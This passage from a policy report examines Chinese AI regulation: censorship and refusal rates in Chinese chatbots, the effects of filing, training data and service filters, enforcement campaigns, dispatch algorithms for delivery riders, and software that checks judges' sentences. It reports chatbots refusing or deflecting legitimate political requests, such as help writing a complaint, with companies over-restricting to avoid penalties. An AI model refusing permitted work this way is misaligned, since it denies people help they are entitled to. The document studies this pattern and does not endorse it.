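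Average refusal rates can also depend heavily on which companies a researcher picks. Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with 58 harmful nonpolitical ones. The difference between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. When they shuffled the national labels among the eight models, a difference at least that large appeared 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the 18-point difference. The experiment with place names is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

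### Four possible causes

The filing tests could produce refusals directly, because a company has to adjust its model until officials accept the answers. Censored training data could have a similar effect without any tests, since a model trained on little text about a protest can't give much information about it. Companies may also restrict political answers more than they've been asked to, because they are more likely to be penalized for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal. A hosted product may also have separate software that blocks questions or removes answers, regardless of how the model would respond.

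These causes overlap. The filing standard tells companies to check their training data and keep a list of blocked keywords, so filing can shape a model's answers through data and filters as well as tests. Companies may also be cautious because of filing. If filing ended, some of these restrictions would probably end too, while others would remain in the text companies use to train their models.

Pan and Xu checked for more ordinary explanations, such as weaker technology or different customers. Thirty of their 145 questions concerned less sensitive subjects that people can read about on Baidu's censored search engine. Chinese and foreign models were much more alike on these questions. A badly made model should have trouble with both kinds of question, so this points to political restriction. It doesn't show who introduced the restriction, or at what stage.

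### Hosted services and open weights

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the company's website or filters. A refusal that occurs only on the company's service comes from the service, while one that occurs in both places comes from the model itself.

Researchers have found censorship both in DeepSeek's service and in its R1 model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through the service in February and March 2025, with Chinese prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *R1dacted* (2025) examined copies of R1 running outside the service and found that they also censored political subjects.

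DeepSeek's filters therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the two studies used different questions, so their results don't show how much each layer contributes. Liu and colleagues can't separate the layers either, because they counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals. A better test would ask the same version of a model identical questions on the company's service and on an independent computer.

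Even that test might miss some of what ordinary users experience. Pan and Xu collected their main results through companies' APIs, then tried some consumer products by hand. Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a new subject and erasing the conversation. Pan and Xu also considered whether repeatedly asking blocked questions could get an account suspended, but did not study it.

Restrictions in a model's weights can remain when the model is used abroad, but developers there can sometimes remove them. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported how one of DeepSeek's open models and a model that researchers had derived from it answered a question about detention camps for Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. The derived model answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs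 in "internment-type facilities". This is only one question, but it suggests that the CAC has limited control over a model once foreign developers start to change it.

### Before and after filing

Comparing the same model before and after filing would measure the effect of the tests most directly. Researchers would need the version a company first submitted, the version officials accepted and a record of any other changes made in between. The CAC and the companies may have this material, but it was not available for any of these studies.

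Pan and Xu made a rougher comparison, between Chinese models released before and after the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the rules and refused 10% of questions. The Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60%. Foreign models' refusal rates changed little over the same period.

This is what we would expect if the rules caused the refusals, but one early model is weak evidence. ChatGLM was developed at a university, and its makers may have had different priorities from Baidu's. The comparison is also between different models, not two versions of one model. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

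China's rules may have affected companies before August 2023. Filing requirements had covered AI-generated text since January of that year, and Chinese internet companies had long experience of censoring social media. So even a sharp change that August would not show how much was due to the new tests and how much to what companies already expected the government to want.

### Chinese and other languages

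If censored text is the main cause, a model should be more restricted in Chinese, because Chinese censors have had more influence over what people write in Chinese. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English across all the models they tested, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. They conclude that training data probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

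Results on other measures are mixed. Kimi's agreement with Party talking points was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the difference between requests set in China and abroad was smaller in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points, than in English, at about 62. This was partly because the models deflected more in Chinese, but counting deflections along with refusals didn't remove the difference between languages.

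In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of models' answers about political figures, Chinese models refused more often when the person was Chinese. But Qwen and DeepSeek had their highest refusal rates in Arabic, which neither Chinese censorship nor filing obviously explains. Some of those refusals may have reflected a real lack of knowledge, since the researchers sometimes counted a model's statement that it didn't recognise a person as a refusal.

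Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and other languages is a weak test of whether filing controls what it says, because filing tests and censored training data could both make it more restricted in Chinese. Chinese officials presumably ask most of their questions in Chinese, and companies have good reason to concentrate on the language their users speak.

There is better evidence for the influence of training data, and it comes from models and software that never went through filing. Before chatbots became popular, the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software learned different associations from each for subjects such as democracy and freedom. More recently, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that distinguished sanitised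 from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated.

The effect may extend to American products. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* of Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of text that developers use to train models. Liu and colleagues summarise this research as showing that exposure to state media can make a model portray Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably. Fortune adds that there is no sign Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

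### Officials' own accounts of changing the models

The most direct evidence that regulation changes what models say comes from the regulators. Pan and Xu quote a CAC report on a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. According to the report, pressure on companies led BaiChuan to stop using questionable data sources, and led 360 and another company to improve their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

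A year later, the CAC described similar changes at larger companies. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and DeepSeek added checks for harmful training data, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a notice on the first phase of that year's campaign. That September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training data and answers.

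The CAC has an interest in presenting its campaigns as successful, and it didn't publish measurements from before and after the changes. Still, these companies would be unlikely to spend money on political filters without regulatory pressure, so state rules probably cause a substantial part of the restriction. It is much less clear how much of that comes from the test before release and how much from the threat of punishment afterwards.

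### Punishing services that break the rules

Filing has little force if companies can ignore it, and Chinese regulators have been punishing companies that do. According to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024. Enforcement has since become much broader, with national campaigns in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the totals from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) and the two Xinhua reports.

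| Campaign | AI products or sites | Accounts | Pieces of content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3,700 | More than 960,000 |
| 2026, first phase | More than 14,000 | More than 26,000 | More than 6 million |
| 2026, second phase, by 2 September | More than 2,400 | More than 49,000 | More than 5.61 million |

The 2025 campaign included local action against unregistered services. TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai officials took down about 2,700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Officials also targeted tools that make people in photographs appear undressed or clone faces or voices without permission.

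Regulators explicitly targeted failure to file or register a model in the first phase in 2026. They also pursued weak content filters, missing labels and attempts to corrupt training data. They removed nine open data sets, and Huawei added a check for filing and labelling to its app store. The national totals don't count unfiled products separately, so the rise from 3,500 to 14,000 doesn't show that filing violations rose fourfold. There were also many more AI products to inspect by 2026.

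Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a CAC notice from 15 September, describes a company in Jiangsu that let users talk to several other companies' models through its two websites without having carried out the required security assessment. The local regulator issued a warning, ordered the company to fix the problem and dealt strictly with the people responsible. In Sichuan, officials ordered a company to take a small program on the messaging app WeChat offline because it lacked both an assessment and labels on its AI-generated content.

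A company that uses an approved model still has to complete its own paperwork. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) describe a company that added a model that had already been filed to its product and assumed it had nothing more to do. Local inspectors told it to complete the appropriate procedure.

Other penalties are unrelated to missing filings. In April 2026 the CAC penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to TechNode (2026). MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that officials in Chongqing investigated and penalised a platform whose chatbot had produced prohibited material. The Chongqing case is especially relevant to chatbot output because a company that can be punished for a prohibited answer has to keep controlling its chatbot after officials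 have approved it.

These penalties may deter a company with one popular app, because going offline could ruin it. They probably deter someone who can quickly open another website less. The published cases cover only services that officials found, so we can't tell from them how many unfiled services are still operating.

### The price of censored data

Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that control over information may make AI less useful to the government that exercises it. An authoritarian government might want software that predicts unrest or identifies opponents, and that software has to learn from what people say and do. But people who fear punishment hide their views, so the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from them. Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma."

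Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 residents support the mayor and half oppose him, and software tries to identify the supporters from their posts. If people can speak freely, 450 supporters and 50 opponents might praise the mayor online. Software that counts everyone who posts praise as a supporter would be right 90% of the time. Now suppose that fear raises the number of opponents who post praise from 50 to 425. Only 450 of the 875 people praising the mayor now support him, so the software is right about 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

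Collecting more posts wouldn't help if the new ones were equally insincere. Yang tested the argument in an experiment with AI censorship software, using Chinese data. The software became less accurate at deciding what to censor as existing censorship and repression increased, and its accuracy fell further during crises, when people were more likely to reveal what they thought. Data from freer countries improved the software, so an authoritarian government can benefit from speech it wouldn't allow at home.

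Censorship also removes information that people did write down. A model trained without reports of a local protest may explain the next one poorly. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), treat this as part of a wider problem of political control over data. It could affect officials as well as citizens, because both increasingly use the same technology. Chinese government guidance, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourages officials to use large models for surveillance and for predicting market fluctuations and natural disasters. It also urges lower-level offices to use the same systems as their superiors, which could spread one model's mistakes through several levels of government.

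Liu and colleagues identify a related problem with the refusals. Chinese censors have tolerated some criticism because leaders learn from it about corrupt officials and failed policies. When a chatbot refuses to help someone write a complaint, the company avoids the risk of a penalty, but leaders may never see information they might have wanted.

### Strong models despite the censorship

Chinese models perform well, which suggests that censorship doesn't badly damage AI in general. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. By August, Khanna's letter put Chinese models potentially only three to six months behind. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed every earlier open-weight model on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Zhu and Lü report that 868 generative AI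 services had completed filing by the end of April 2026, and more have since, so the procedure hasn't kept the industry from growing quickly.

Kimi K2 Thinking shows that political restrictions can have little effect on a model's other abilities. In CAISI's tests, it was among the most censored Chinese models when asked in Chinese, but it scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. ChinaTalk's earlier *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* similarly found that leading Chinese models stayed close to ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

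This is strong evidence against the idea that a country has to allow free political speech to build good AI. It is weaker evidence against Yang's argument, which concerns predictions about people who are hiding something. A model can learn algebra without anyone revealing a political opinion, and a programmer's code usually works the same way whatever the programmer thinks of the Party. We can't assume that censorship caused the remaining gap with American models, since American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also explain it.

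The government can avoid some of the drawbacks by giving its own analysts less restricted models. Filing doesn't apply to systems that the public can't use, and officials can collect foreign text that ordinary Chinese readers can't see. A less restricted model might give a minister an accurate history of a banned protest movement, but it couldn't recover opinions that citizens were too frightened to express.

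To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare the predictions of the state's own systems with what citizens later did, including during crises. Neither the mathematics and programming scores nor the studies of public chatbots test this.

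## Audits of the algorithms that direct Chinese gig workers

China also regulates algorithms that have little to do with political speech, including the dispatch algorithms of food-delivery companies such as Meituan. A dispatch algorithm assigns each order to a rider and sets the delivery time limit and pay. China has more than 12 million delivery riders, according to Economic Daily's *织密新就业群体保障网* (2026), a discussion among labour experts. Disclosing the algorithms' rules might help ordinary people even under an authoritarian government, because riders have good reason to want to know them and the Party has no obvious reason to keep them secret.

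### How the software sets times, routes and pay

When a customer orders lunch, the platform predicts how long the restaurant will take to cook it and how long the ride will take. It then chooses a rider, often one already carrying other orders in the same direction, and plans a route between the stops. In 2021 Meituan said it calculated four estimates of the delivery time and gave the rider the longest, to guard against predictions that were too short.

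The countdown starts as soon as the customer orders, so a slow kitchen or a flooded street uses up the rider's time. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), Zhai Zhongguo, a rider in Tianjin, described a usual limit of 30 minutes, which the platform extended to about 50 in heavy rain. Some housing compounds didn't let scooters in, and Zhai needed at least 20 minutes to walk in and out of them. If the software doesn't allow for this, the walk takes up at least two-thirds of the usual limit.

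Pay is also hard to predict. Fang Lianquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Economic Daily that some platforms combine a base price with extra payments for distance, time of day and good ratings, and often change the formula. Fang said platforms have long set these rules on their own.

Software that learns from past deliveries can also make its own deadlines shorter. Suppose a careful rider needs 35 minutes for a trip and a rider who runs red lights needs 29. If half the riders run the lights, the average is 32 minutes. A platform that uses the average as its limit will then mark every careful rider as late. If half of the careful riders respond by running the lights too, the average falls to 30.5 minutes, and the next limit is tighter still. (Real systems use more information than this, but they face the same problem if they treat dangerous riding as evidence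 of how long a trip takes.)

The public learned about this pressure largely from "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an article that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. The journalist Lai Youxuan did more than six months of fieldwork for it. Sheehan notes that the article drew on research by Chinese sociologists of labour and caused a massive outcry against the companies. Within a year, the government had drafted rules on algorithms that schedule workers.

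### From one article on workers to the 2026 guidelines

Under Article 20 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, companies that schedule workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that distribute orders and calculate pay and hours. The article sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day. Article 8 requires companies to review their own algorithms regularly, which is a form of self-audit.

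In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign on platform algorithms that ran until February 2025. It covered delivery work as well as manipulated trending lists, personalised price increases and feeds that show users only more of what they already like. Companies first inspected themselves, and regulators then checked those inspections. The agencies told delivery platforms to publish their rules for estimating times, calculating fees and planning routes. They also warned platforms against cutting delivery times so far that late deliveries, traffic violations and accidents increased. If the agencies had published the rates of all three from before and after the campaign, the figures would have been a good test of whether it worked.

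The Party then became more directly involved through its Central Social Work Department, which worked with other departments on the algorithms of eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the work to 25 in 2026, according to Legal Daily's *中央社会工作部维护新就业群体合法权益* (2026). The department's deputy head, Zhao Shitang, said it had made progress.

On 26 April 2026 the government published guidelines on gig workers from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. They cover the roughly 84 million people in what officials call new forms of employment, including couriers, ride-hailing drivers and online marketers. Platforms must make their algorithms more transparent and give workers the right to know about, take part in and choose algorithm rules. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) adds that companies must consult unions and worker representatives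 on how they divide income, set prices and estimate how long a task takes. Companies must also regularly audit their algorithms, assess their safety and file them.

An audit is of limited use to riders who can't see the result, and Caixin mentions no right to see it. Other Chinese audit provisions are also limited. Guidance issued by the market regulator in February 2026 encourages but doesn't require platforms to keep full audit records when they correct an algorithm, according to CCTV News's *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026). A separate rule, in force since May 2025, requires companies that hold personal information on more than 10 million people to audit how they handle it at least every two years. But that audit is mainly about data protection, so a platform could handle its riders' location data properly and still give them too little time for deliveries.

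The labour ministry published draft rules in October 2026 that would make some of this binding. Platforms would have to explain their algorithms to both workers and the authorities. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) reports that a person would also have to review any decision to ban a worker's account, and that companies would have 48 hours to investigate and answer a complaint about pay, hours, bans or performance reviews. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned that weak enforcement and financial pressure could limit the rules' effect.

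According to *让数千万人走出算法之困* (Guo, 2026), the draft also includes a principle called "taking the middle of the algorithm", under which platforms should base their targets on a moderate result instead of the strictest one the software can produce. Seven agencies had already told delivery companies to do this in July 2021. The ministry's decision to write the principle into a regulation five years later suggests that many companies had not followed the advice.

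### What the platforms changed

The most visible change is the "red-light pause", which extends the delivery limit by the time a rider spends at traffic lights. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that the pause began in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026 and that Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD promised trials in Beijing. In November the official union federation announced further concessions, according to Yicai Global's *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers*. The table shows who vouches for each change.

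| Change | Companies | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Time at red lights added back | Platforms in parts of Suzhou, with trials promised in Beijing | The companies, and a Suzhou rider interviewed by state media |
| Customers see a range of arrival times instead of one exact time | Delivery platforms | The CAC |
| No more penalties for late delivery | Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale | The official union federation |
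| Average commission cut to about 9% (a promise) | Lalamove, a delivery and moving service | The official union federation |
| Local minimum hourly wage written into drivers' agreements | Didi, T3Go | The official union federation |
| Eleven rounds of algorithm disclosure | Meituan | A researcher at Meituan's own institute |
| Forced log-off after 12 hours of deliveries | Meituan | The official unions' newspaper, and a rider it interviewed |

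Meituan's disclosures explain to riders how it assigns orders, sets prices and decides on rewards and penalties. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, opened a website in 2025 that describes how it recommends videos. Its algorithm estimates how likely a user is to take actions such as finishing or sharing a video, and gives each action a weight. Without the actual weights, a reader can't work out why one video ranked above another. Similarly, a rider who knows that distance affects pay, but not by how much, can't check whether a payment is correct.

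The forced log-off has the best supporting detail, although it comes from one person. Wan Denghui, a rider who films his working day for a large online audience, told Workers' Daily (*"防疲劳"机制实行一年*, 2026) that Meituan had logged him off more than 200 times in just over a year and that he now felt less tired. But he had worked those hours because he needed the money, and the log-off doesn't replace the lost income. Meituan also presumably can't stop riders from switching to a competitor's app.

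Ending late penalties may also have limited effect. A platform can stop fining late riders and still send them fewer or worse orders, which wouldn't show on a pay slip. Riders would also still earn more by going faster. A rider who works ten hours and takes 20 minutes per delivery completes 30. If running red lights saves two minutes each time, the rider completes 33 and, at 5 yuan a delivery, earns another 15 yuan. The red-light pause extends the deadline but doesn't remove that incentive, because waiting at lights still takes time the rider could spend on other deliveries.

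Research on ride-hailing drivers suggests that this hidden kind of pressure is real. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (2026) did fieldwork in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu for *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*. They found that drivers commonly "nurture" their accounts, working in ways that maintain the accounts' standing in the dispatch system. They also found that drivers' incomes persistently diverged from their efforts, and that what platforms did differed from the rules. The study is independent of the platforms, but it concerns drivers and doesn't measure the effect of any one disclosure rule.

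Official and company statements show that platforms changed some of their rules, but not that riders now earn more, ride more slowly or have fewer accidents.

### A claim for workers, or a hold on companies

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it gives workers a claim they can press. A rider who knows the formula can show that it sets a payment at 7 yuan when only 5 arrived, rather than just complain that the payment seems low. This resembles the "rightful resistance" of Chinese villagers who used the state's own rules against local officials. The October draft would strengthen such a claim with its 48-hour deadline. It would also let workers name both the platform and its local contractor in a legal dispute, which would make it harder for each to blame the other.

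Bargaining could extend this from a single payment to the rule behind it. The official unions chose five subjects for their talks with platforms: order allocation, income and commissions, hours and rest, time estimates and routes, and rewards and penalties. Riders complain about these issues, and some of the reported concessions are worth money.

The less hopeful interpretation is that disclosure mainly gives the Party power over large private companies and credit with the public. The guidelines support much of this. In the translation by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, their aims include guiding gig workers "to listen to and follow the Party" and extending Party organisations and Party work to all groups of gig workers by 2027, with help from the unions. Officials are also supposed to encourage "reasonable expectations" about income (Xinhua, *China strengthens protection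 of rights, interests in new occupations*, 2026), which a union that answered to its members would probably not choose as a goal.

Officials also seek upward disclosure from riders and platforms. Legal Daily reports that the Social Work Department has gig workers help collect public opinion and look for hidden risks. Riders are well placed to do this because they visit thousands of buildings and talk to the people in them. In Shenzhen, a 2025 decision by the city's legislature promotes a system in which platforms report on their employment practices, and has the internet regulator supervise how platforms write their algorithm rules.

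Workers can't choose a different union, because Chinese law allows only unions that belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Party leads. In February 2021 Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who had criticised the platforms and organised large online groups where riders helped one another. This was five months after the *Renwu* article, while officials were responding to the same complaints. The government was willing to act on riders' grievances but not to let riders organise independently.

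China Labour Bulletin's *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a report by a labour rights group in Hong Kong, judged that the official unions' work with riders was still mostly for show. The official union federation has been much more active since. It plans to recruit at least 7.5 million gig workers in five years, according to Zou (2026), in *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections*. But its recent talks with platforms look more like a government programme than ordinary bargaining, because unions that bargain freely can't usually announce in advance how many employers will agree. In August 2026 the federation said that 18 platforms would sign agreements covering 25 million workers by the end of the year, according to 香港中通社's *中國將推平台算法協商明確勞動者5方面權益* (2026). By 10 November, 18 companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers.

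The agreements can still have value. Riders acting alone have little bargaining power against Meituan, and a state-backed union may win concessions that an independent one couldn't. The Party can gain control over a company by forcing it to treat its workers better. In that case both interpretations are partly right, and the disagreement is about what happens when workers want something that officials don't.

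### Evidence that would tell them apart

Accident figures would show whether riders are safer, and the government may already have much of the data. Its occupational injury scheme pays riders who are hurt while carrying out an order, and 34.59 million gig workers had enrolled by the end of July 2026. Researchers could compare injuries per million orders in the parts of Suzhou that introduced the red-light pause and the parts that didn't, before and after the change. Total claims would be misleading because the scheme went nationwide on 1 July, only weeks before the trial, and claims would rise as more people were insured.

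A fall in injuries could mean that disclosure gives workers a real claim, or that the state is pressing platforms because the Party wants credit with the public. The results of riders' complaints would better distinguish the two. If disclosure gives workers a real claim, riders who cite a published rule should recover deducted pay and banned accounts more often than riders who don't. They should also win in months when no campaign is under way and in cities where officials have shown no interest. If platforms grant complaints only during campaigns, the pressure is coming from the state.

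It also matters which issues workers win on. Red lights are an easy issue for officials because running them endangers pedestrians as well as riders, and waiting at them costs the platforms little. Raising the base price per order would cost the platforms more, and it conflicts with the advice about reasonable expectations. Minutes of the union talks would show whether worker representatives asked for a higher base price and what the union did with the request. The federation says it will guide platforms to publish the results promptly, but the results alone wouldn't show which demands the union dropped.

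## Consistency software and unpublished judgments in Chinese courts

In China, judges' superiors use software to check whether judges decide cases the way others have, under a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, repeatedly urged judges to follow the policy. In February 2019 the court published a reform plan that called for compulsory reports on searches for similar cases, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law.

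The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance defines a similar case as one that already has a final judgment and resembles the new case in its basic facts, disputed points and legal questions. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020) explains that judges must search for such cases in some situations, such as before taking a case to a meeting of senior judges for advice. In November 2021 the court extended this duty to more kinds of case, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

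Judges can draw on seven groups of earlier cases. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022) describes them as a pyramid, with Guiding Cases that all courts must follow at the top and a local court's own earlier decisions at the bottom. But Lu Xu, who studied more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021, disputes the common view that Guiding Cases effectively bind the courts in *Rethinking China’s Emerging Case Law System*. Xu argues that compulsory searches have done much more to spread the influence of earlier cases.

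According to China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (2020), the policy aims to apply the law uniformly and restrict judges' discretion. Less discretion makes it harder for a judge to reward someone who paid a bribe, but also harder to deal sensibly with facts that lawmakers didn't foresee.

Some of the software only gives advice. In a drunk-driving case, for example, a judge can select the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and see the average sentence in similar cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, reports that judges remain free to ignore these recommendations. Jiangsu's high court has a stricter platform, which reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from the prediction by more than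 a fixed threshold.

In some courts, a judge who receives a warning must explain the departure to court leaders before proceeding. Drawing on fieldwork and documents, Luo describes this in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* as a presumption against independent reasoning. Some platforms also propose a correction. One provincial high court told Luo it was moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

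### A draft sentence of 20 months

Suppose a judge drafts a 20-month sentence for theft. The software finds comparable theft cases across the province, where the average sentence is 12 months and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the sentences vary) is 3 months. The draft is 8 months, or about 2.7 standard deviations, above the average. If court leaders have set the alert at two standard deviations, the software flags the draft because it falls outside the range of 6 to 18 months.

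If the sentences follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 200 would be this long, so the judge's superiors have good reason to review it. The victim's family may have bribed the judge. But the thief may instead have stolen a diabetic's insulin, which could justify the longer sentence, and the software will miss this unless someone has programmed it to check for such details.

Now suppose court leaders limit the comparison to the judge's own district, where the average is 17 months and the standard deviation is still 3. The table shows the results for the same two sentences.

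| Comparison | Average | Range without an alert | A 20-month sentence | A 10-month sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole province | 12 months | 6 to 18 months | Flagged | Accepted |
| Judge's own district | 17 months | 11 to 23 months | Accepted | Flagged |

The law and the theft are the same in both rows, but the lenient judge now gets the warning, so whoever chooses the comparison cases sets the norm. Luo found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide which cases count as similar.

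The norm can also become stricter without anyone deciding to change it. If judges replace every flagged sentence in the province with the 12-month average, the standard deviation falls from 3 months to about 2.6. The software then flags a sentence at about 17 months instead of 18.

### What a harsher list does to a sentence

Experimental evidence suggests that the choice of cases affects sentencing even when nobody issues an alert. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, asked 94 law students to sentence the same four offenders. Most of the students had passed China's national legal examination. For each crime, the researchers ranked 30 relevant cases from the lightest sentence to the harshest. Each student then read six of them, from a list that leaned towards light sentences, leaned towards harsh ones,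 or was balanced. The table gives the average sentences in months.

| Crime | Lighter list | Balanced list | Harsher list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

Students who read the harsher list sentenced the robber to about a year more than students who read the balanced one. The increases for robbery, rape and murder were statistically significant, while the lighter lists had no significant effect. The researchers made 12 comparisons, so one or two of these results could be due to chance, but average sentences rose with the harsher list for all four crimes.

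The students had little practical experience of sentencing, and experienced judges might rely more on their own judgment. But the students didn't have to justify an unusual sentence to a superior, and a judge who does may follow the list more closely.

Every case on the lists was real and relevant, so a court official who wanted longer sentences could get them by changing which cases appeared first, without inventing cases or giving orders.

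### Supervising the judges and their supervisors

Court leaders, such as court presidents and division heads, used to approve judgments before judges could issue them. Leaders could use this power in secret, which led to widespread corruption, according to *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023). Reforms in 2015 ended the practice, made judges responsible for their decisions for life, and required courts to record any intervention by a leader. Some leaders then became afraid to supervise at all, in case they were accused of interfering.

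The reforms still let leaders supervise four types of case: group disputes that could affect social stability, difficult cases with a large impact on society, cases in which somebody has reported the judge for misconduct, and cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A judge can therefore attract supervision just by departing from earlier decisions. Leaders can then read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider or send the case to a committee.

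In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, the intermediate court built a platform that looks for these cases and sends them to a leader, who must choose a response from a fixed list. The platform records the choice, the leader's reasons and the result, as well as any failure to respond. It can also alert the next higher court, or freeze a case when the judge misses a deadline. The court's rules forbid leaders from giving judges oral instructions.

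The Yibin platform monitors supervisors as well as judges. A leader who wants a friend to win a lawsuit now has to either leave a record of intervening or avoid the platform. Papagianneas cites research showing that leaders elsewhere often avoided having their interventions recorded, because they had enough power over judges' careers to discourage judges from recording them. But the same research found that the duty to record made leaders hesitate to intervene.

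The high court of Jiangxi province tried to let information move both up and down the court system. When a higher court overturns a decision, the Jiangxi court's platform invites the original judge to agree or object. The Jiangxi court acknowledged in its own report that lower-court judges were reluctant to object, that higher-court judges were unhappy when they did, and that some local courts made little use of the platform.

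These accounts describe how the judiciary wants the platforms to work. Papagianneas relied mainly on official reports about model projects and makes no claim about how the platforms affect judges' behaviour. In Luo's fieldwork, however, judges in one Jiangsu court called software that drafts whole judgments "multiple-choice justice" that left little room for their own views. Luo doesn't report how many judges felt this way.

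### Whether sentences became more alike

None of this research measures whether disparities fell after courts installed the software. *Equality before the Law* (2021) offers one way to measure inconsistency. Software trained to predict judgments learns the patterns in them, so researchers can use it to measure how much different groups of judgments differ. This can reveal a disparity but doesn't show whether alerts reduced it.

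A better test would follow courts that introduced alerts at different times and compare how much their sentences for similar crimes varied before and after. Researchers would need judgments from cases the alerts affected and cases they didn't, and would need to know which judgments the courts had withheld. If a court stops publishing its most unusual sentences, its published record will look more consistent even though it treats defendants as before.

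### Shenzhen's trial system

Shenzhen's courts have gone further than most in bringing AI into judges' daily work. On 28 June 2024 they introduced a system built on a large language model, which they had trained further on laws, judgments and legal scholarship. Eleven judges worked on the project full time. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, visited about twenty local judges and developers in 2024 and described the system in Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026).

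The system summarises the parties' documents, identifies what they disagree about and suggests questions for the hearing. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts the legal reasons for the judgment, and the judge revises the draft. The courts stress that the judge remains responsible throughout.

The model will generate arguments for whatever the judge has decided, which may make mistakes harder to catch. A judge who writes out the reasons for a bad decision may notice that they don't work, but may miss this when the model supplies a fluent defence. Liu calls this possible effect an "echo of bias", but says there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm it.

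Shenzhen's system differs from the alerts because it starts with the judge's own view, while Shanghai's concentrates on correcting errors. But courts can also use a drafting system's output for supervision. National guidance from 2022 bars AI from replacing judges and allows its output only as a reference for deciding cases or for supervising and managing trials.

The main published results concern speed. By June 2026 the system had helped with more than 600,000 cases. Judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (about 50%) more than in 2024. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports these figures, which come from the court itself. The system covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents.

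The increase doesn't show how much time the software saved. The number of cases per judge also rises when more people sue, when judges leave or when a court receives more simple disputes. Liu found that judges who handle small-loan cases had little interest in the system because those cases rarely need complicated reasoning. Yet a few thousand extra loan cases could raise a court's average considerably.

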